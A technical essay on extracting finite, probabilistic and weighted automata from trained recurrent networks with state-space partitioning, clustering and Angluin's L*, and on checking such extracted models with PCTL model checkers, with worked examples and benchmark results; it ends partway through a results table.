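# Extracting automata from recurrent networks, and what it teaches about verifying transformers

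## What is extracted, what is checked, and what a guarantee needs

Automaton extraction builds a small finite-state machine that imitates a trained neural network. The network processes sequences of symbols, such as words or log entries, using thousands or billions of numbers fixed in training. The finite-state machine does roughly the same job with a handful of states, few enough to draw on paper. Researchers began extracting automata from recurrent neural networks in the 1990s, largely to find out what rules the networks had learned. A program called a model checker can also answer questions about the finite-state machine, including questions about sequences of any length, that no amount of testing on the network would settle.

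Large language models are now mostly transformers, which work differently inside from recurrent networks, and it isn't obvious how much of the older procedure carries over. Judging that requires some terms from neural networks, automata theory and probabilistic verification. An extracted model is an automaton or Markov chain built to imitate a trained network.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

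Both kinds of network work over an alphabet, which is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. In toy examples the alphabet is {a, b}. For a language model the symbols are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and there are tens of thousands of them. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) starts from an informal definition of a language model as a collection of conditional probabilities. For every string so far, the model gives a distribution over what comes next, and one of the options is a special end symbol. The probability of a whole string is the product of these conditional probabilities. For example, the probability of "ab" is the probability of a at the start, times the probability of b after a, times the probability of the end symbol after ab.

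Under this definition, a model can have a valid distribution at every step and still never finish a sequence, which matters for verification. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss is heads or tails with equal probability. After heads, every later toss is heads. After tails, the next event is either another tails or the end of the sequence, with equal probability. Each conditional distribution is valid, but the finite sequences have a total probability of only ½. The other ½ belongs to an infinite run of heads, so half the time the model never finishes.

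A recurrent neural network keeps a list of real numbers, its state vector, and updates it once per symbol. In symbols, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$: the new state vector $h_t$ depends on the old one and on $x_t$, a vector that encodes the current symbol. The function $f$ is the same at every step, so the network has no fixed input length, and whatever it retains about the past has to fit into $h_t$. To process "aba" it makes three updates. A further function then turns the last state vector into an output, which is either a verdict (accept or reject) or a distribution over the next symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that a network of the accept-or-reject kind already is a deterministic state machine, though possibly an infinite one. (On a real computer the numbers have finite precision,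 so strictly speaking the machine is finite. But a hundred 32-bit numbers have $2^{3200}$ possible settings, which is no help to anyone.)

The transformer, introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), has no such running state. It uses attention instead. At each position, the network computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and every earlier one. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the network uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values. A mask hides later positions, so a prediction can depend only on tokens already there. After several such layers, a final linear map and another softmax produce the probabilities of the next token.

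A transformer works from a record that grows with every token, up to a limit set by its designers, rather than from one vector of fixed length. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them, which a recurrent network resembles much more closely than a transformer does. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) present an extraction method that needs only a network's probabilities. It can therefore be run on a transformer, but they write that the analogy to automata breaks down in that case.

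### Three kinds of automaton

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has finitely many states, including one starting state. Each state is either accepting or rejecting, and has exactly one successor for each symbol. For example, a DFA with two states, Even and Odd, can recognize the strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's. It starts in Even, which is accepting, and switches states when it reads an a but not when it reads a b. On "aba", it moves to Odd, stays there, and returns to Even, so it accepts the string. It only has to remember its current state, so longer strings need no more memory.

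A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA, has the same states and arrows, but each state carries a distribution over the next symbol, with stopping as one of the options. Suppose that in Even the probabilities are 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for stopping, and that in Odd they are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0 for stopping. Then "aba" has probability

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.024.$$

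A PDFA is still called "deterministic" because only the choice of symbol is random; the current state and the symbol together determine the next state. These numbers form a distribution over finite strings only if a stop can be reached from every state. The coin that sticks on heads is a small PDFA that fails this condition.

PDFAs are the natural target when the network is a recurrent language model. According to Weiss and colleagues, the only difference between the two is that the network may have unboundedly many reachable states, and hence unboundedly many different next-symbol distributions. Extracting a PDFA means assuming that most of those states are near-duplicates.

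Weighted automata are more general and somewhat stranger. Such an automaton has a starting vector $\alpha$, a final vector $\beta$, and one matrix $W$ for each symbol, and the value of a string is the product of all of them in order. Weiss (2021), in *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, writes it as

$$A(w) = \alpha \cdot W_{w_1} \cdot W_{w_2} \cdots W_{w_n} \cdot \beta.$$

For a tiny case, let

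$$\alpha = (1, 0), \quad W_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \beta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On "aab" the vector goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) to (1, 2), the b changes nothing, and the final product is 2. This automaton counts the a's, and it needs only two states because its memory is a vector of two numbers that can grow. A PDFA is the special case in which each row of each matrix has at most one non-zero entry and the entries are probabilities. In general the weights need not be probabilities and may be negative, which is inconvenient for a checker that takes probabilities as input.

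### Markov chains and the properties people check on them

Probabilistic verification usually starts from a discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, defines a DTMC as a set of states, an initial state, a table of transition probabilities that sum to 1 over the transitions leaving each state, and labels such as "hazard" or "goal" that mark the states of interest. The next state depends only on the current one.

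The PDFA above becomes a DTMC if it generates its own symbols and the symbol labels are dropped from its transitions. From Even, the chain moves to Odd with probability 0.5, stays in Even with 0.3, and moves with 0.2 to a new state, Stopped, which it never leaves. From Odd, it moves to Even with 0.6 and stays in Odd with 0.4. This works only because the symbols come from the automaton's own distribution. If a user supplies some of them, the analysis needs either an assumption about the user or a richer kind of model that leaves the user's choices open.

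Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, is a language for writing requirements on such chains. A requirement combines a condition on paths through the chain with a bound on its probability. In the syntax that PRISM's *The P operator* documents, for instance,

`P<=0.01 [ F "fail" ]`

means that the probability of eventually reaching a state with the label "fail" is at most 0.01. F stands for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". Writing `F<=20` in place of `F` restricts the condition to the first 20 steps, and that number is the horizon of the property. Without it, the horizon is infinite. One can also leave the bound out and write `P=?`, which returns the probability itself. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a robot wandering over a grid of six squares as their running example, and one of their requirements is that with probability at least 0.9 it never visits a hazard square: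 `P>=0.9 [ G !"hazard" ]`.

A probabilistic model checker, such as the well-known PRISM or Storm, takes the chain and the formula and computes the answer. For an unbounded "eventually" property, it usually solves a system of linear equations rather than simulating the chain. Each state has an unknown, the probability of reaching the target from there. The unknown is 1 for target states and 0 for states with no route to the target. For any other state, it is the average of the successors' unknowns, weighted by the transition probabilities. Solving the system takes time polynomial in the number of states. In practice, checkers often solve it by iteration because chains get large.

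### One check by hand

In one example, a system in its working state finishes with probability 0.90, retries with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01 at each step. Finishing and failing are final, while a retry returns the system to the working state. The requirement, given by the formula above, is that the probability of eventually failing is at most 0.01.

Let $x$ be the probability of eventually failing from the working state. Either the system fails now, or it retries and faces the same odds again, so

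$$x = 0.01 + 0.09\,x, \qquad x = \frac{0.01}{0.91} \approx 0.011.$$

The system violates the requirement, although each single step meets it, because the loop adds another chance of failure every time the system goes round it. The failure probability is exactly 0.01 over one step, which meets the requirement, but 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0109 over two, which already violates it. Most of the excess comes in the early steps because retries are rare. If the system instead finished with probability 0.10 and retried with 0.89, the probability of eventually failing would be 0.01/0.11, about 0.09. The failure rate per step would still be 0.01, so measuring that alone would not distinguish the two systems.

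### From the network to the extracted model and back

Model checkers routinely handle loops and unbounded behaviour, which is much of their attraction for people who work on neural networks. Sequence models have no fixed input size, but the standard verifiers for feed-forward networks analyse a single pass on an input of fixed size. If we could turn a network into an automaton or a Markov chain, decades of verification theory would apply to it.

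The argument then has three steps. First, someone replaces the network with an extracted model, for example by partitioning the network's state space into regions or by using Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton from the answers to queries. Second, a model checker evaluates a property on the extracted model. Third, someone attributes the verdict to the network. The second step is a mathematical calculation, and errors there are rare. Almost all errors occur in the first step, and people discover them, if at all, in the third.

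The retry example shows that a small extraction error can make a verified claim false for the network. Suppose the network's true probabilities are 0.90 for finishing, 0.09 for retrying and 0.01 for failing, and the extracted model has 0.901, 0.09 and 0.009. The model checker computes 0.009/0.91, or about 0.0099, and reports that the requirement holds. This is true for the extracted model but false for the network, because two of the extracted probabilities are off by 0.001.

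A guarantee about the network must specify the property, the inputs it covers, and a bound on the error from replacing the network with the extracted model.

The property includes its horizon, since the same system can pass at one step and fail at two. The inputs might be every string over the alphabet, strings drawn from a stated distribution, or the continuations of a single prompt, and each choice makes a different claim even when the formula is the same. A PCTL formula holds or fails in a particular state of the chain, so checking it from the state for one prompt does not show whether it holds for another.

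The error bound is the item most often missing. In the 2017 work, Weiss and colleagues compare two approximations of the same recurrent network and stop when the two agree, but they state that this agreement does not guarantee equivalence with the network. A bound can also change the conclusion. Suppose that in the faulty extraction the retry probability is known to be exact and the failure probability to be within 0.001 of the truth. The true probability of eventual failure is then between 0.008/0.91 and 0.010/0.91, or roughly 0.0088 to 0.0110. The limit of 0.01 falls inside that interval, so the verdict should be "undecided" until someone improves the extraction or loosens the requirement.

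A recent example that has all three items is *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026), which studies a small GPT-2 transformer that plans manufacturing steps. One property they check is that the model eventually completes a plan with its operations in the permitted order. The inputs are the part descriptions in a test set, and each has its own Markov chain, whose states are token sequences. The extraction cuts off unlikely continuations, and the error bound is the total probability cut off, since the computed value can fall below the true one by at most that amount. They also cut every sequence at 20 tokens by default and count the probability of the cut sequences as part of the error. This limit matters little for short manufacturing plans, but it gives up the unbounded horizon, which was a main reason for wanting a model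 checker.

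## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

Automaton extraction began with attempts to inspect small recurrent networks. In the late 1980s, researchers trained networks on strings from simple grammars, grouped the resulting state vectors by similarity, and found that the groups often matched the states of the grammar's own automaton. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a thesis whose first part surveys the field, notes that this work did not record how the network moves between groups, so nobody could run them as an automaton. In the early 1990s, C. Lee Giles and colleagues added the transitions between groups.

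### Cutting the state space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996) give the fullest account of their method in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks have N state neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1. Omlin and Giles split each neuron's range into q equal intervals, which divides the space of state vectors into $q^N$ cells, and treat each cell as a possible state of a DFA. One state neuron is also the network's output, and a DFA state is accepting if that neuron's value is above 0.5.

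The search starts in the cell that contains the network's initial vector. It feeds the network each symbol of the alphabet and adds an arrow to the cell containing the resulting vector. If that cell is new, it becomes a DFA state from which the search later continues. The search is breadth-first, so it tries shorter strings before longer ones, and it ends when every state has an outgoing arrow for every symbol. A standard minimization algorithm then merges states that accept exactly the same continuations. In a small worked example with two neurons and q = 3, the search reaches six of the nine cells, and the minimized DFA accepts exactly the strings without three consecutive 0s.

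Many vectors share a cell, and the procedure uses the first one it reaches to determine whether the state accepts and where each symbol leads. This keeps the automaton deterministic. But if two vectors in one cell would go to different cells on the same symbol, the automaton records only one of the moves, and the procedure doesn't detect the conflict.

A larger q makes such collisions rarer. To choose q, Omlin and Giles extract a DFA with q = 2, then 3, and so on, and keep the first one that classifies the whole training set correctly. They tested this on a random language with a ten-state DFA, training 25 networks of eight neurons on each of five training sets. With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 4.59% of random strings of length 1,000, and the DFAs chosen by this rule misclassified 0.02%. Other DFAs extracted from the same networks with larger values of q also fitted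 the training set, but misclassified 4.41%.

This is an excellent result for learning the grammar, which was Omlin and Giles's goal, but a poor one for verification. Two classifiers whose error rates differ by 4.57 percentage points must disagree on at least 4.57% of the strings. A property proved on the DFA would hold for the language but could easily fail for the network.

### State explosion and clustering

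Eight neurons with q = 2 give 256 cells, and with q = 3 they give 6,561. A network with 50 state dimensions has

$$2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$$

cells at the coarsest possible setting. A program that visited a million of them per second would need about 36 years. Recurrent networks in practical use have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Omlin and Giles relied on the search visiting only the cells that some string reaches. If the vectors form tight clusters, a few cells cover each cluster. But the cuts are at fixed places regardless of the network, so a cluster that straddles the cut in ten of the 50 dimensions can spread across $2^{10}$ = 1,024 cells. The search would have to explore each of these separately before minimization could merge them.

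In their work on DFAs, Weiss and colleagues tried the method on GRUs and LSTMs, more recent networks with internal gates that regulate how much of the old state vector survives each update. With q = 2 and a limit of 1,000 seconds, the search did not finish. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, although the networks had learned languages with DFAs of ten states or fewer. They were also missing so many arrows that they could process almost no string of length 1,000 to the end. On the strings they could process, they agreed with the networks more than 99% of the time. This may be weak evidence that the method worked, because with so many cells available nearly every vector may have had its own, in which case the automaton was mostly a list of the strings already explored.

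With clustering, the number of cells does not depend on the dimension of the state vectors. One records the vectors that the network produces on a set of strings and runs k-means, which places k centres among them and assigns each vector to its nearest centre, giving k cells. Some researchers then ran the breadth-first search from the centres, while others counted the moves between clusters and kept the most frequent one for each state and symbol. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) still uses clustering to build machines that translate one string into another. It clusters a recurrent network's states, takes the most common transition, and splits states where the transitions conflict.

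The difficulty is now choosing k, the number of clusters. If k is too small, a cluster mixes vectors that should belong to different states. The usual remedy is to repeat the extraction with many values of k and keep the best result. Clustering also assumes that nearby vectors behave alike, but training does nothing to ensure this.

### Learning from queries

Automata theory already had a way to find a DFA without looking inside the system. Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, learns from a teacher who answers two kinds of question. The teacher says whether a given string belongs to the language (a membership query) and whether a proposed DFA is correct (an equivalence query). If the proposed DFA is wrong, the teacher must also supply a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies.

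L* keeps an observation table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. An entry is 1 if the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. Some of the prefixes represent states. The others extend those prefixes by one symbol and determine the automaton's transitions.

For example, L* can learn the language of strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's. It starts with the empty string as its only state and its only suffix. The empty string has zero a's, so its entry is 1. Its extension a gets 0 and its extension b gets 1. The row for b matches the row for the empty string, so b leads back to that state. The row for a doesn't match it, so a becomes a second state, and L* queries its extensions aa and ab.

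| Prefix | Role | Followed by nothing |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | state | 1 |
| a | state | 0 |
| b | extension | 1 |
| aa | extension | 1 |
| ab | extension | 0 |

Every extension now matches some state, so L* can build a complete DFA. From the empty string's state, a leads to the second state and b leads back to the same state. From the second state, a leads back to the first, because the row for aa matches the row for the empty string, and b again leaves the state unchanged. This is the Even and Odd automaton, found with five membership queries, and a teacher would accept it.

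Two-state languages never need a counterexample, because one state accepts, the other rejects, and a single symbol leads from the first to the second. Counterexamples matter from three states upwards. Suppose the language consists of the strings whose number of a's is divisible by three. The first five queries give 1 for the empty string and for b, and 0 for a, aa and ab. The strings a and aa look identical, so L* proposes a two-state DFA that accepts only strings with no a's. The teacher replies with aaa, which belongs to the language. This reveals that a and aa differ once another a follows, so L* adds the suffix a as a column:

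| Prefix | Role | Followed by nothing | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | state | 1 | 0 |
| a | state | 0 | 0 |
| aa | state | 0 | 1 |
| b | extension | 1 | 0 |
| ab | extension | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | extension | 1 | 0 |
| aab | extension | 0 | 1 |

The row for aa no longer matches the row for a, so aa becomes a third state, and the next proposal is correct. Every counterexample adds at least one new state, and L* never proposes more states than the smallest correct DFA has. Therefore, if the language is regular (some DFA recognizes it) and the teacher is reliable, L* ends with a correct DFA.

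A trained network can answer only one of the teacher's two kinds of query. For a membership query, one runs the network on the string and checks whether it accepts. The network cannot answer an equivalence query, and testing cannot fully replace one. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite set of test strings, another machine passes every test and still differs from the proposed automaton somewhere. Conformance testing can do better under an assumption, for instance that the true system has at most k more states than the proposal. Muskardin and Pill, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use conformance testing of this kind to look for counterexamples in recurrent networks, without regard to their inner structure. But there is no good reason to assume any particular k for a neural network. Random sampling, the other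 obvious substitute, gives statistical bounds but finds rare disagreements slowly.

### Two hypotheses checked against each other

Weiss and colleagues combined the two families. L* builds a candidate DFA, and partitioning the network's state space gives a second, independent automaton to compare it with. If the two automata disagree about a string, running the network on that string shows which automaton is wrong about it.

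The comparison searches both machines in parallel, breadth-first. Each string leads to a state of the proposed DFA and to a state vector, which lies in some cell of the partition. The search records which DFA state goes with which cell and checks for two kinds of conflict.

The simpler kind arises when the search reaches a string that the network and the DFA classify differently. That string is a counterexample, and it goes back to L*.

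The other kind arises when two strings, say u and v, land in the same cell but in different states of the DFA. Because L* proposes only minimal DFAs, some suffix s separates those two states, so the DFA accepts one of us and vs and rejects the other. The partition, on the other hand, treats u and v as equivalent. The algorithm runs the network on both extended strings. If the DFA is wrong about either one, that string is a counterexample. If the DFA is right about both, the network really does distinguish u from v, and the cell is too coarse. The algorithm then splits it with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points with as wide a margin as possible. The boundary may be curved, and it separates the newly arrived vector from the earlier ones in the cell. Each such split adds exactly one cell, so the partition grows with the number of conflicts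 rather than with the dimension of the network. (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud later used hyperplanes, which are flat cuts, to partition the space for the same kind of query.)

Because the partition begins as a single cell, the search can stop too early. Suppose that the network has learned the divisible-by-three language perfectly, that L* has proposed its faulty two-state automaton, and that the partition has only two cells, one holding the vector for the empty string and the other holding the vectors for both a and aa. The search reaches aa, which the network and the proposed automaton both reject. Since the search has already visited the cell containing aa's vector, it goes no further and never tries aaa, so the two automata agree even though both are wrong.

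As a precaution, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string in advance as candidate counterexamples. They also make the first split along the ten or so dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which creates up to 1,024 cells at once. These measures helped but did not fully solve the problem. In one of the LSTM experiments, the procedure extracted a two-state automaton from a network trained on a five-state language, and average agreement across that group of three networks fell to about 93%.

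The method guarantees that the extracted DFA is never more complicated than the network's behaviour, but the DFA may be much simpler. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the string through the network to confirm that the network and the DFA disagree. L* adds states only in response to the network's outputs, so every state in the final DFA corresponds to a distinction that the network makes.

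### Where the method worked and where it stalled

The usual benchmark is a set of seven small languages over {0, 1} that Tomita published in 1982. One contains the strings without three consecutive 0s, and another contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with 100 units per layer on each language. Their method recovered all seven correctly, each in under two seconds.

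They then generated 54 random languages, with minimal DFAs of five or ten states over alphabets of three or five symbols, and trained one network on each. With a limit of 30 seconds per extraction, 36 of the 54 runs recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. Many of the remaining runs timed out with an automaton that was too large but still faithful. For example, the automaton extracted from one GRU trained on a ten-state language had 155 states, but the automata in its group averaged over 99.8% agreement with their networks at every length tested. Agreement was lowest, at about 93%, for large LSTMs trained on ten-state languages.

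Regular languages favour the method, so the next test used balanced parentheses, a language that no DFA can recognize because it requires counting how many parentheses are open, with no upper limit. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 strings of parentheses and letters, with nesting up to depth 11, and gave each extraction 400 seconds. Each counterexample increased the nesting depth that the extracted automaton could handle by one, and the correct automata reached depth 8 for both networks. When they replaced the parallel search with random sampling, L* reached only depth 2 on the GRU and 3 on the LSTM. Most random strings are unbalanced, so an automaton that rejects nearly everything agrees with the network on nearly every sample. The parallel search found a counterexample with two levels of nesting in 1.2 seconds, while random sampling took 32.6 seconds. Clustering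 did worse than either method. With up to 100 clusters, k-means produced only automata whose languages resembled balanced parentheses to depth 3 and included some unbalanced strings.

Late in the GRU run, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The network had classified its whole training set correctly, and the random sampler never found a string like it.

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses that end in .com, .net or a form like .co.uk. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found within seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, along with "2hs.net" and "5x.nem". The same generator produced the training and test strings, so the perfect test score covered only the kinds of string the generator tends to produce. Random sampling found nothing in 400 seconds, and k-means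 returned an automaton that rejects every string.

The query method also failed to produce a usable model of this network. After 178 seconds L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, and the next refinement ran out of time. The 134-state DFA was close to random guessing in its accuracy on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA describes what the network does. Such cases also take a lot of computation, because the table L* fills in has about 5,100 rows for 134 states and 38 symbols, and each new suffix adds a column of that length. Every irregularity in the network can add states, because L* does not account for noise and treats each odd answer as part of the language. Large alphabets increase the computation even for a well-behaved network. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses recorded behaviour instead of queries, and a type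 of automaton that can handle very large or infinite alphabets.

An intermediate case is a GRU trained on simple lists in the JSON data format, which again had perfect training and test scores but accepted malformed lists such as "[S,". In 400 seconds the extraction reached 441 states without finishing, yet the resulting DFA agreed with the network on the training set and on every sampled string. A model checker could handle this DFA easily, but a person would learn little from a drawing of it.

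Extraction succeeds when the network has learned a small regular language. Otherwise it yields counterexamples and an automaton that keeps growing. For verification, the counterexamples may be more valuable than the automaton. Anyone can check that the email network accepts "25.net" by running it on those six characters, without an extracted model or a bound on extraction error.

### Does the automaton describe the network or the method?

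If two state vectors are exactly equal, the same further input will produce the same later states and outputs, because the network applies the same function to both. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies how a recurrent network learns to track whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s, and uses this principle to build its automaton. Vectors that are only close may lead to different outputs, but every method based on cells or clusters merges them.

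Kolen (1994), in *Fool's Gold*, criticized this step. Two states of an automaton count as the same only if they produce the same outputs on every future input, and being close together in space does not guarantee that. He used the example of a network with three state units and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After ten steps all of them still gave the same output. By step 17 some gave A and others B, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network can occupy. In such a chaotic system, making the cells smaller only delays the problem. The points in any one cell eventually diverge, so a deterministic network looks like a machine that changes state at random.

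His other argument concerns what an observer chooses to record. In his example, an observer checks a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel at regular intervals and writes l or r according to the side it is on. Over all possible speeds, the records consist of runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly equal length. No finite automaton can describe this pattern, but a context-free grammar, the next more powerful class, can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheel produces records that need a more powerful class still. Kolen concluded that it is the "researcher's bias" that makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

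The wheel argument is the weaker of the two when applied to a recurrent network that classifies strings. Jacobsson credits Peter Tiňo with observing that Kolen's argument may also depend on dividing continuous time into steps, whereas a recurrent network already moves in discrete steps, one per symbol. An observer also can't redefine the outputs of an accept-or-reject network, such as whether it accepts "25.net".

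The argument from chaos is harder to dismiss, and the replies to it depend on what the network has learned. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network which robustly models a regular language must organize its state space to correspond to the language's automaton. Much depends on the word "robustly", which roughly means that the network keeps giving the right answers when small disturbances hit its state. A chaotic network would not. Experiments from the same years suggest that trained networks are often robust in this sense. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, trained networks only on short strings, and these networks often classified every test string correctly at lengths up to 1,000. Omlin and Giles found that errors rose with length, from 0.84% on strings of up to 15 symbols to 4.61% at length 100, and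 they attributed this to instability in the network's internal states. But the error rate at length 1,000 was no higher, which would be surprising if nearby state vectors kept drifting apart.

Casey's theorem doesn't help with an unfamiliar network, because we don't know whether its premise holds. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) makes the same point about L*, since a network may generalize well on a regular language without being regular itself. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) found that some trained networks induce languages that no finite automaton matches. As a practical test, they proposed refining the partition repeatedly to see whether the number of states levels off. If it keeps growing, the language is probably not regular. The test can never be conclusive, because growth might stop at the next refinement,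 but it does make Kolen's objection measurable.

Later evidence shows that the extraction method matters a great deal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied k-means to several kinds of recurrent network on all seven Tomita languages. For each pairing of network and language, they trained from ten random starting points and extracted a DFA with every k from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 DFAs. All the networks had perfect training accuracy. On the two hardest languages, one of which requires even numbers of both symbols, the LSTMs and GRUs never yielded a correct DFA. Only second-order networks, whose update multiplies the state by the input, and a close relative did. In the even-numbers language, flipping any single symbol of an even-length string changes whether it is accepted, so strings that look almost the same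 must often end up in different states.

Wang and colleagues suggest that gated networks may keep their states in regions that distance alone cannot separate, and use their gates to tell them apart. The results of Weiss and colleagues fit this explanation. Their method, which uses curved boundaries and checks each split against the network's own outputs, recovered the same two languages from GRUs in under two seconds. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups trained different networks on different data, and Weiss and colleagues kept only networks that also scored at least 99.9% on a separate set of strings. Still, the k-means results alone would have made it seem reasonable to conclude, wrongly, that GRUs do not contain the automaton.

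The success rates that Wang and colleagues report also understate what k-means can do, because they include attempts that could not have succeeded, where k was smaller than the number of states in the correct DFA. Average accuracy, however, makes the method look better than it is. For the language of repeated 10s, the DFAs extracted from one of the simplest network types had nearly perfect accuracy on average, but only about 10% of them were exactly right.

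Both of these measures compare the extracted DFA with the grammar, not with the network. Jacobsson had earlier complained that none of the studies in his survey tested fidelity separately from accuracy, and that most of them used networks that performed so well that the two could hardly differ. They do differ in one of the experiments of Weiss and colleagues. An LSTM was trained to recognize the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them, and it scored perfectly on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds L* proposed exactly the automaton for that language, so its accuracy was perfect. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network also accepts "aca11", which is not in the language, and by the end of the 400 seconds the automaton had grown to 118 states.

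## Extracting probabilistic and weighted automata from recurrent networks

A DFA only classifies strings as accepted or rejected, which captures almost nothing about a language model. The softmax gives every symbol a positive probability after every prefix, so the model can produce any string, and the exact DFA for the strings it can produce has one state and accepts everything. An extracted model has to reproduce the probabilities, because they contain what the network has learned.

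### L* with a tolerance

Weiss and colleagues (2019) adapted L* to extract PDFAs. They kept the observation table but changed the entry for each prefix and suffix to the probability that the network gives to the suffix's last symbol, given everything before it. They didn't use the probability of the whole string because thirty symbols with probability 0.5 each already give about one in a billion, and at that size all rows look alike. The first columns are the single symbols and the stop symbol, so each row starts as a complete next-symbol distribution.

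To merge the network's near-duplicate distributions, they also treated two rows as equal if no entry differed by more than a tolerance t, often 0.1.

This relaxed equality is not transitive, which breaks the way L* builds states. In an example from Weiss and colleagues with t = 0.1, the table contains the prefixes aa, aaa and b. If each is extended by one more b, the probability that the next symbol is a is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. So aa equals aaa, and aaa equals b, but aa and b differ by 0.2. With ordinary equality, there would be only one way to group the rows. Here aaa could share a state with either aa or b, and each choice can lead to a different automaton.

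Their procedure first groups the prefixes with a standard clustering algorithm. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol, to keep the automaton deterministic. Next it splits groups along the column with the widest spread until all members of each group are equal within the tolerance. That can break determinism again, so a last round of splitting restores it. In the example, aa and aaa share a state and b gets its own. Each state's distribution is an average over its prefixes, weighted by the probability the network assigns them. The final automaton has four states and stays within 0.1 of its target everywhere, although it merges three of the target's states into one.

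For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues sample up to 500 strings from the network and from the proposed PDFA and compare the two after every prefix. As with DFAs, sampling easily misses rare disagreements. If a disagreement appears in one in a thousand of the network's strings, a sample of 500 of them will miss it about 60% of the time. They can prove only that, whenever the algorithm stops, the PDFA is within t of the network on every prefix in the table.

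The tolerance is looser than it sounds, because it applies to each symbol separately. Suppose one distribution spreads probability evenly over ten symbols and another over ten different symbols. No single symbol's probability differs by more than 0.1, so the two count as equal at t = 0.1, even though they never produce the same symbol. Their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. (Weiss and colleagues use that name for the largest difference on a single symbol, which here is only 0.1.) This may explain why one of their runs, on a language with 20 symbols, produced a PDFA with a single state at t = 0.1. With t = 0.05 and no cut-off for rare symbols, the same network yielded 152 states and a far better match.

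In most runs they also did not explore past any symbol with a probability below 0.01, because networks rarely learn a probability of exactly zero, and a symbol that never occurred in training may lead to many junk states. The PDFA still needs a transition for such a symbol, so the procedure points it to a known state that looks similar. This is sensible for compressing a network. In a safety check, though, the rare symbol may be the very failure being checked for, and the PDFA's behavior after it is a guess.

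### How well the PDFAs matched

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two-layer LSTMs. Ten had learned languages from SPiCe, a 2016 competition in predicting the next symbol, and three had learned small cyclic languages designed to need unlimited memory. They compared the PDFAs with weighted automata obtained by a spectral method, explained below, and with n-grams, which use counts to predict the next symbol from the previous n − 1. The word error rate is the share of positions at which the extracted model and the network differ on the most likely next symbol. The ranking score, NDCG, adds up the network's probabilities for the extracted model's top few symbols, giving less weight to lower-ranked ones, and divides by the same sum for the network's top symbols, so a perfect score is 1.

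| Language | Symbols | PDFA states | PDFA word error rate | Spectral word error rate | n-gram word error rate | PDFA ranking score | PDFA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.129 | 1.000 | 15 s |
| SPiCe 0 | 4 | 4,988 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.987 | 0.3 h |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 962 | 0.080 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.972 | 0.8 h |
| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 152 | 0.093 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.971 | 0.4 h |
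| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 4,999 | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.079 | 0.716 | 0.8 h |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 4,999 | 0.301 | 0.453 | 0.099 | 0.829 | 0.7 h |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 5,000 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.285 | 0.644 | 2.5 h |

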